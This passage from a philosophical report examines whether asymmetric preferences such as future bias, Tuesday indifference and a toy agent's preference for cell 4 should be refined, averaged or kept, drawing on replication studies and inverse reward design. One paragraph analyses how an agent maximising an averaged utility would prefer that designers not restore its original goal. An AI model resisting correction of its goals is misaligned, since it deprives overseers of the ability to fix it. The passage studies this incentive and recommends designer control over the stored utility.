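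These results have not held up well. El Habibi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Unsuccessful replications and extensions of Temporal Value Asymmetry*, closely repeated the data-entry study and the comparison with a stranger, and found no support for the effect. Caruso himself, with Latham and Miller, gave a similar task to 856 people, and future work did not earn significantly more than past work, whether the worker was the participant, a friend or a stranger. Both the neutralists' charge of selectiveness and Fernandes's objection to Prior relied on the 2008 finding.

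Payment measures preferences only indirectly, whereas Greene and three co-authors asked about them directly. They gave each of 813 people one of eight versions of a story about an astronaut on a ten-year voyage. In four versions, the ship's food dispenser serves bland meals, except for one favourite or one strongly disliked meal, and the astronaut wakes up unsure whether that meal has already come. Participants rated whether they would prefer to learn that it came yesterday or will come tomorrow. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is the strongest future bias, the average was 5.76 when the participant was the astronaut and 4.87 when the astronaut was a man called Freddie. Most people were future-biased in both cases, and a second study with 353 people confirmed the result for Freddie. People were less future-biased in the other four versions, which concerned a prize or embarrassing photos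 back on Earth.

The researchers suggested that people were imagining themselves in Freddie's place, which is hard to do with an anonymous stranger. Caruso, Latham and Miller tested this by asking some participants to imagine a medical scenario in detail before stating a preference about a different one. They found no effect on future bias in a sample of 834. Among those who hadn't done this exercise, 51.5 percent wanted their own day of pain to be in the past, 24.2 percent wanted it in the future and the rest had no preference. So the bias is common, but not as common as philosophers have tended to assume.

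### Ten past meals against one future meal

When the past and future events are equally bad, people may use time only to break a tie. Greene and colleagues therefore repeated the astronaut experiment with Parfit's ratio of ten to one. Each participant saw one version, and the table gives the percentage with the future-biased preference:

| | Own meals | Freddie's meals |
|---|---|---|
| Ten disliked meals in the past preferred to one in the future | 62.5% | 77.1% |
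| One favourite meal in the future preferred to ten in the past | 12.9% | 16.2% |

For unpleasant meals, most people agreed with Parfit, and they did so for Freddie as well as for themselves. For pleasant meals, most people preferred the ten past ones. (The results come from 302 people, after the researchers excluded 220 who skipped questions or failed an attention check.)

If ten meals matter ten times as much as one, most people's w is below 0.1 for bad meals and above 0.1 for good ones. This difference is hard to explain on Prior's reading, because a past pleasure is over in exactly the same sense as a past pain. Greene and colleagues say that without a reason to treat pleasure and pain differently, the result undermines the claim that future bias is a rational response to a metaphysical difference. Neutralists who could no longer use the contrast between oneself and others could use the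 contrast between pleasure and pain instead.

Relief might explain the difference, since people feel it about past pains but not past pleasures. According to Caruso, Latham and Miller, Christoph Hoerl proposed in 2022 that relief evolved because looking forward to it helps people go through with unpleasant but useful things, such as dental work. Hoerl also suggested that future bias may be a label for the effects of several mechanisms, in which case no single diagnosis will fit the whole preference.

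Memory is a further complication, because Parfit's patient takes a drug that removes it and the astronaut doesn't. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose between ten painful events in the past and one in the future. If they would never remember the past events, most hoped for the ten. If their memories were about to return, they showed no clear preference. Adding memory traces to the tenseless model therefore breaks the symmetry, but it can't explain Parfit's hope. It makes past pain worse, and a missing distinction can explain a preference only if it favours the state that the agent prefers.

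In their own experiments, Shardlow and colleagues separated the effect of memory from that of timing by offering choices between two past pains or between two future pains. For example, people might choose between an hour of pain that they would remember and ten hours that they would not. Memory appeared to matter more, relative to the pain itself, when the pain was in the past. People also differed widely in their preferences and in their reasons for them.

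### A by-product of attending to what can change

Suhler and Callender's answer is closest to the third reading. In *Thank Goodness That Argument Is Over* (2012), they explain the asymmetry through psychology and evolution, and say that this undercuts Prior's argument. Fernandes gives an explanation of this kind. Emotions direct our attention and effort, and it is useful to direct them at what we can still affect. Feeling more strongly about the future is generally so useful that the habit extends to cases where nobody can do anything, as when Parfit's patient waits for the nurse. On this explanation, the patient is like the agent that learned to value the east end because every good example happened to come from there.

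If this is right, people should be less biased when they can affect the past. In *Future bias in action*, Latham, Miller and colleagues (2020) described such scenarios to participants and found less future bias, though still a substantial amount. Evidence for the emotional step is mixed. An influential study from 2007 found that anticipating events evokes stronger emotions than looking back on them. According to FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, Chin and Feldman (2025) replicated this finding for menstruation but only partly for Thanksgiving Day and vacations.

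Tarsney (2017), in *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, objects to defending the asymmetry as a useful heuristic based on the direction of causation. He describes an agent who must choose between a greater pain in the past and a lesser one in the future. The preference affects what the agent does in this case, so its defender has to say whether choosing the greater past pain would be rational, not just that the habit is useful elsewhere.

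### Origin and justification

Philosophers who broadly agree about the origin of future bias disagree about whether it is justified. Greene and Sullivan think that the emotions behind it distort our judgement. John Martin Fischer holds that evolution selected the bias and that it has some justification because it contributes to our survival and flourishing, though Travis Timmerman disputes his argument. Latham and colleagues suggest that the bias may be a rational response to what we can control, because it weakens when the past is open to influence. Each conclusion needs a premise about value or rationality in addition to the causal history.

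If the standard is what people endorse on reflection, the pay difference found in 2008 was a mistake, since it disappeared when people could compare their answers. The preference about pain is not a mistake by that standard, because Latham and colleagues found that participants thought their future-biased preferences were correct. A neutralist can reply that people may endorse a bias, and cite the pill example.

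The verdict also depends on what the model is meant to include. A model with a direction of causation is appropriate for deciding what to do next, and preferring to be in state A breaks none of its symmetries. A neutralist judging how well a whole life has gone can reasonably leave out the present moment, and the patient's hope then needs a justification from outside the model. Parfit's patient is neither deciding what to do nor judging his whole life. He can't affect either operation and wants to know what lies ahead of him, so anyone who calls his hope a mistake first has to argue for one of the two models.

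## Whether to refine the model, revise the goal or keep the asymmetry

A tester can rarely be sure why a utility is asymmetric. The preference for cell 4 may look like an effect of the numbering, but a charger or a typing error could also explain it. The designer still has to choose a remedy, and one that suits one explanation can do harm under another. Adding a variable to the model makes sense if the model lacks a distinction, but it would entrench a typing error.

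### Adding a label and adding a belief

"Refining the model" can mean two things. A designer can add a label that lets the agent express its preference, like the row F = (0, 0, 0, 1) that marked the sleeper's cell. "Stand where F is 1" is then a well-defined goal, but the agent expects the same percepts as before. Or the agent can come to believe that the world contains a further difference, such as one end of the corridor being warmer. That belief could be false, and it changes what the agent expects a thermometer to read.

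A label needs no evidence, because adding it commits nobody to anything about the corridor. A belief does need evidence, and a preference seems to be the wrong kind. Let D be the hypothesis that the two ends differ in some way that matters to the goal, and let W be the fact that the utility favours cell 4. Bayes' rule gives

P(D | W) / P(not D | W) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(W | D) / P(W | not D)].

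If the utility's origin had nothing to do with the ends, W is equally likely with or without D. The last ratio is then 1, so the agent's confidence in D should not change. Raising it because the agent wants cell 4 would be wishful thinking.

But that ratio need not be 1, because the designers, evolution or experience that produced the utility function may have been influenced by something the model leaves out.

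### When a utility carries information

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a designed agent treat its reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in the context where the designer wrote it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by a true reward they know only implicitly.

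In the corridor example, the strength of this evidence depends on which tests the designer ran. If the agent always started in cell 4 and stayed there, a designer who valued both ends might never have noticed that the utility omitted one. If some tests began in cell 1, the designer would have seen the agent leave one end and cross to the other. If the designer kept the utility after seeing that, it is decent evidence that they value the ends differently. The corridor examples and calculations in this section are original to this report.

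The evidence a tick provides also depends on how many ticks the form allows. If it allows only one, a designer who is indifferent between the ends ticks cell 4 half the time. So does a designer who prefers one end, if each end is equally likely to be the favourite. The ratio is then 1, so the tick is no evidence that the designer has a preference, although it shows which end the designer prefers if there is one. Now suppose the form allows several ticks, and one in five indifferent designers carelessly ticks only one end. Then a tenth of indifferent designers tick only cell 4, compared with half of those who have a preference, so the ratio is 5.

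Evolution can also build information into a utility function. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want food and sex for their own sake when evolution selects for descendants. They show that an agent with a perfect understanding of the world's causes and statistics would do strictly better if it valued only descendants. But natural selection can adjust a taste for carrots far more easily than it can equip a brain with knowledge of vitamin A, so tastes make up for what the agent doesn't understand.

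In their model, an agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a meal, and then either succeeds or fails at reproducing. Let Δ be the amount by which accepting actually raises the chance of success, and δ the agent's estimate of Δ. Success has utility 1 and accepting adds utility y, so the agent accepts when y + δ > 0. Raising y slightly changes only the decisions where δ is close to −y, so the best y is the one for which Δ averages zero in those cases. If the agent always underestimates Δ by 0.2, the best y is 0.2, and if its estimates are accurate, the best y is 0.

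*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) has a similar model, in which the utility function contains information accumulated through natural selection and the individual adds local information, such as where the food is. For example, people seem to like the smell of mates whose immune systems are compatible with their own. Somebody who had never heard of immune systems could correctly infer from this preference that two potential mates differed in some further way.

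Both models imply that refining the world model can also require changing the goal. An agent that learns the full benefit of eating but keeps its bonus of 0.2 counts the same benefit twice. Likewise, a designer who rewarded cell 4 because the model had no battery should remove that reward after adding a battery and a charging point.

The information also concerns the source's goal, which the agent may not share. Natural selection favours tastes that led to offspring, but Rayo and Robson remark that people readily give up expected offspring to consume more of other things. A person can learn a fact about immune systems from a smell without gaining a reason to choose a mate by it. A designed agent is different because it was built to serve its designer's aims.

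Similarly, an agent can keep a preference it learned from experience after losing the memory of that experience. A robot that once fell down a shaft at one end of the corridor may still avoid that end after someone wipes its map.

The inference from preference to world therefore works when the process that formed the utility would probably have produced a different one without the difference in the world. The surroundings must also still resemble those in which the utility was formed, and the agent must not have already used the same evidence. If someone typed a number into a model whose cell numbering was never tied to real places, the first condition fails. Even when the inference succeeds, it supports only the vague belief that something about cell 4 matters, and someone still has to find out what that is.

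### Preferences with nothing behind them

The search may find no explanation for the asymmetry. The owner of the goal may know everything about the corridor, be able to point to the end they want, and have written the utility correctly, yet have no further reason for the preference. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should act on such a brute asymmetry.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. He cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, though when Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anybody. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will be worse, that he will be the one to suffer it, and that Tuesday is merely part of a conventional calendar. Another man has Within-a-Mile-Altruism. He gives generously to flood victims who live within a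 mile of his home but won't help those who live a mile and a quarter away. Parfit thinks both men are irrational because their concern depends on a purely positional property that draws an arbitrary line.

The symmetry test treats these two cases differently. In a model of a repeating week whose days differ only in name, moving every day forward by one is a symmetry, so all seven days share an orbit. A utility that gives an hour of pain the value 0 on Tuesdays and −1 on other days is not invariant, and averaging it over the orbit gives −6/7 for every day. But the altruist's model must include distances from his home, since they affect how long it takes him to reach people. Every symmetry then preserves those distances, so his utility can be invariant even though its one-mile threshold is arbitrary.

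It is hard to say what is wrong with such preferences. Podgorski points out that the problem can't be just that they depend on something outside the pain itself, because whose pain it is also lies outside the pain, and parents aren't irrational to care more about their own child's. The remaining objection is that the preferences are arbitrary, which in this debate means that the difference provides no reason for the preference. Followers of David Hume, who held that reason cannot condemn a desire unless the desire rests on a mistake, reply that no basic preference needs a reason. They can still object to incoherent preferences, such as circular ones, but preferring cell 4 to cell 1 is not incoherent.

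### Street's coherent eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street defends the man who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out the defence and then attacks it. Parfit's story suggests that the man's preferences change at midnight, which would complicate the case by setting his Monday self against his Tuesday self. Street therefore imagines Indy, who is indifferent to pain on past, present and future Tuesdays. Indy goes through a regular psychological cycle, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, so he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way. With these details filled in, he no longer seems irrational.

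The objection is that Indy then isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. Suppose he must choose between two sessions in an experience machine. One would give him intense suffering on a Tuesday, with his detachment switched off and a false belief that it was Wednesday. The other would give him moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday session, he cares about the suffering and not the day. If he chooses the Tuesday session, he is as strange as Parfit's man.

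This choice, like moving the charging point in the corridor, separates the feature that might justify the preference from the label that accompanied it. Street's description makes Indy reasonable by adding the missing distinction that pain feels different on Tuesdays, so it gives little support to a preference that rests on no such difference.

Street's more general view does support such preferences. On Street's Humean constructivism, a person's reasons depend on their own values, so someone whose values are eccentric but sufficiently coherent is making no mistake. Examples include a person devoted to counting blades of grass and, more disturbingly, a coherent Caligula who values torturing people. *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster, 2017) develops this view by calling a moral judgement objective if it holds from every standpoint, whereas a realist requires it to be true independently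 of anyone's attitudes. A wish for cell 4 would fail both conditions, which for the realist leaves open whether the person is wrong to have it, and for the constructivist means only that other people needn't share it.

Street also uses the eccentrics to argue against realists that, if there were truths about value that didn't depend on anybody's attitudes, we should expect to be hopeless at recognising them, just as the grass-counter would be. *moral lottery* (2011) replies that this treats every possible system of values as equally likely to be true, like tickets in a lottery, and that nothing requires us to do so. The reply is fair, but anyone who wants to correct an eccentric must then rely on their own view of what is plausible. That is more than enough in the case of torture, but less helpful for a harmless preference between two ends of a corridor.

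### What a Humean and an objectivist would advise

A Humean would tell the owner to check whether the preference rests on false beliefs or conflicts with other things they want. Parfit calls one version of this view the Deliberative Theory, which says that people have most reason to do what would best achieve what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. An owner who wants cell 4 because they wrongly believe the charger is there should drop the preference. If the preference survives these checks, the Humean would advise keeping it and giving up other things to satisfy it, as with any other desire.

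An objectivist about reasons, such as Parfit, would ask whether anything about cell 4 is worth wanting. If nothing is, the preference provides no reason to go there. But Parfit thinks nobody is irrational for loving or hating cold showers, and he defends the whim, borrowed from Thomas Nagel, of wanting there to be parsley on the moon. A liking for cell 4 could also count as a whim if the agent gives up nothing to satisfy it. But if the ends are equally good and crossing means giving something up, an agent that crosses gets the worse of two outcomes because of a cell's number. Parfit says of the man who disregards Tuesdays that "preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational", and the same reasoning applies here on a smaller scale.

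Objectivists wouldn't necessarily recommend averaging, however. Chappell (2021) notes in *Parfit's Ethics* that a sophisticated subjectivist can accept a requirement to treat like cases alike, and that the man could meet it by becoming indifferent to agony on every day. He would then be more consistent but even more badly wrong. In the model of the week, the utility is invariant whether an hour of pain is worth 0, −6/7 or −1, as long as the value is the same every day. An objectivist wants −1 because pain is bad, which the symmetry can't show.

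Subjectivists can also use David Sobel's suggestion, reported by Chappell, that if people will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. On Tuesday, Parfit's man will have every reason to want the agony to stop, so he has a reason on Monday to avoid it. The principle gives no such reason against wanting cell 4, because nobody will later regret that the agent stood there.

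With an artificial agent, a Humean also has to decide whose values count. If the agent exists to carry out its owner's wishes, a brute preference that arose in training has no authority of its own, and a Humean would tell the agent to follow the owner. The dispute with the objectivist then matters only if the owner is the one with the eccentric preference.

### Comparing the remedies

The designer has five main options:

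| Remedy | When it is suitable | Harm if the diagnosis is wrong | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the utility over orbits | Surplus structure, or an error that omitted one end | The agent ignores a real difference between the ends | Yes, if somebody has kept U |
| Merge each orbit into one state | Surplus structure, if states stand for whole situations | The agent can't represent which end it is at | Not from the merged model alone |
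| Add a variable | Missing distinction | A mistake looks justified | Yes, by deleting the variable and whatever now depends on it |
| Keep U in its original model and predict with a finer one | Brute asymmetry, or a goal that is right as it stands | The agent keeps acting on a mistake or a number | Yes |
| Ask the goal's owner | Whenever there is an owner to ask | Delay, or an answer that depends on the wording | Yes, since asking changes nothing by itself |

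Merging is the hardest to reverse because different models can shrink to the same one. In the two-state version of the corridor, "move" takes E to M, and takes M to E or M with equal probability. A ring of six cells can produce the same model if the agent perceives "end" in every third cell and "middle" in the others, and moves to a random neighbour. Each "end" cell has two "middle" neighbours, and each "middle" cell has one neighbour of each kind, so merging gives the same transition probabilities. Someone with only the two-state model couldn't tell whether it came from a corridor with two ends or a ring with none.

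Averaging is easy to reverse in principle, since four numbers are enough to restore U. But the agent may have a reason to oppose the reversal. Suppose it is in cell 1 and maximises Ū, so staying there earns ½ at every step. If somebody restored U, the agent would move to cell 4 and, as measured by Ū, earn nothing while it crossed the middle cells. It would therefore prefer that nobody restore U. The designer should store the original utility where the agent can't alter it, and keep control of the decision to restore it.

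Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, has suggested keeping the utility function defined on the original model. An agent that cares about people can then learn a finer model of how the world of people behaves, with particles as part of the detail, without restating its goal in terms of particles. Each state of the finer model corresponds to a state of the original model, so the old utility function still applies. De Blanc's agent, by contrast, adopts a new model and then searches for a translation between the two.

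Kosoy's approach handles a symmetric corridor well, but it can't recover information the agent never had. Suppose the agent gets a thermometer and finds that one end is warm and the other cold. If it never knew which end it was at, its percepts fit two refinements equally well, one with cell 4 warm and one with cell 4 cold. An agent that gives each a probability of ½ values both ends at ½, so it behaves as it would under Ū until it learns from a builder or a map which end is cell 4. That seems better than letting a random search pick an end. A harder problem is that people's values may not belong to any single model. Someone may think about a house in terms of both its price and the family that lived there, and neither description refines the other.

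### A worked decision

To see how the probabilities affect the choice, suppose a designer assigns 0.5 to surplus structure, 0.3 to a missing distinction and 0.2 to a specification error, in which somebody swapped the two ends and the intended utility was (1, 0, 0, 0). The agent knows it is in cell 1. Crossing to cell 4 lowers its utility by a total of c, and reaching the right end is worth 1. If the asymmetry is surplus structure, the two ends are equally good.

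The designer can also take a measurement, such as checking whether only one end has a charger. The chance of finding a difference between the two ends is 0.1 if the diagnosis is surplus structure, 0.8 if it is a missing distinction and 0.3 if it is an error. All these numbers are illustrative.

| | Surplus structure | Missing distinction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the measurement | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
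| Chance that the measurement separates the ends | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Product of the two | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Probability if it does | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Gain from crossing, before the cost | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The products add up to 0.35, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities. An agent that follows U crosses, while an agent that follows Ū stays in cell 1. The expected advantage of following U is therefore

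P(missing distinction) − P(error) − c.

With c = 0.1, the advantage of crossing is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0 before the measurement, so the agent is indifferent. If the measurement separates the ends, the advantage rises to about 0.41 and the agent should cross. If it doesn't, the probabilities become about 0.69, 0.09 and 0.22, and the agent should stay.

The result depends on what kind of error is likely. If the designer meant to reward both ends but left one out, then under the "error" hypothesis crossing gains nothing and loses only the penalty c for crossing. The condition for crossing becomes P(missing distinction) > c, and the agent should cross even without a measurement.

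The table has no column for brute asymmetry. Suppose we move 0.1 of the probability from surplus structure to this possibility. A Humean would then enter 1 for reaching cell 4, because the owner simply wants it, so the expected advantage before the measurement is 0.1 and the agent should cross. An objectivist who thinks the preference gives no reason at all would enter 0, which makes the agent indifferent again. Their disagreement about reasons changes only one number in the calculation, but measuring the corridor can't settle it.

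### Investigate first and merge later

The calculation supports treating an asymmetry as a reason to investigate and delaying any irreversible merging. Without the measurement, the agent can do no better than stay where it is. The measurement has a 0.35 chance of giving a result that makes crossing worth about 0.41 more than staying, so it is worth about 0.145. An agent that has already merged the two ends can't use the result. Merging first is worthwhile only if the benefit of the smaller model exceeds 0.145 minus the utility lost by measuring. Motivationalists about symmetries in physics would approve of investigating before merging, and so, presumably, would Colthurst, whose preference for invariant utilities can yield to other considerations.

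One objection is that an investigator who looks long enough will always find some difference, such as a scuff on the floor. A search for any difference at all might distinguish the ends with probability 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9 under the three explanations. Finding one would then barely change the probabilities of the explanations, to 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. The designer should decide in advance which difference to look for and why the goal might depend on it.

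Delay can also do harm. If a reward model scores answers differently according to the user's race, its developers shouldn't keep using those scores while they investigate the cause. They can average the scores across races now, save the originals, and restore any difference that proves to be justified. Putting off a merger therefore doesn't require acting on U in the meantime.

The policy could also take a lot of work, because learned utilities probably contain many small asymmetries. Designers can ignore those that affect no choice, and can stop investigating the others when the next test would take more effort than it is worth. When to stop depends on the stakes. If the missing distinction were worth 10 instead of 1, a probability of 0.03 would count for as much as 0.3 does in the example. Designers therefore need evidence for the stakes too, because someone who can always imagine a sleeper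 in mortal danger at cell 4 will never stop investigating.

An agent could also respond to this uncertainty by avoiding risk instead of maximising expected value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used their estimates of the designer's true goal to plan risk-averse behaviour, and found that this could help to reduce the side effects of a badly specified reward. An extremely risk-averse agent would judge each plan by its worst case, which is 0 for staying in cell 1, if the goal really was cell 4, and −c for crossing, if somebody swapped the ends. It would therefore stay put even after the measurement had made a missing distinction four times as likely as an error. That is a poor way to look after a sleeper, but it is sensible if a mistaken crossing could do serious damage.

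Finally, an agent that simply maximises U has no reason to follow the policy. It would give up some utility for a lamp that helped it find cell 4, but none to learn whether it should want cell 4, since the answer could only distract it from going there. The value of 0.145 applies only to a designer, or to an agent that treats U as evidence about a goal it doesn't fully know.
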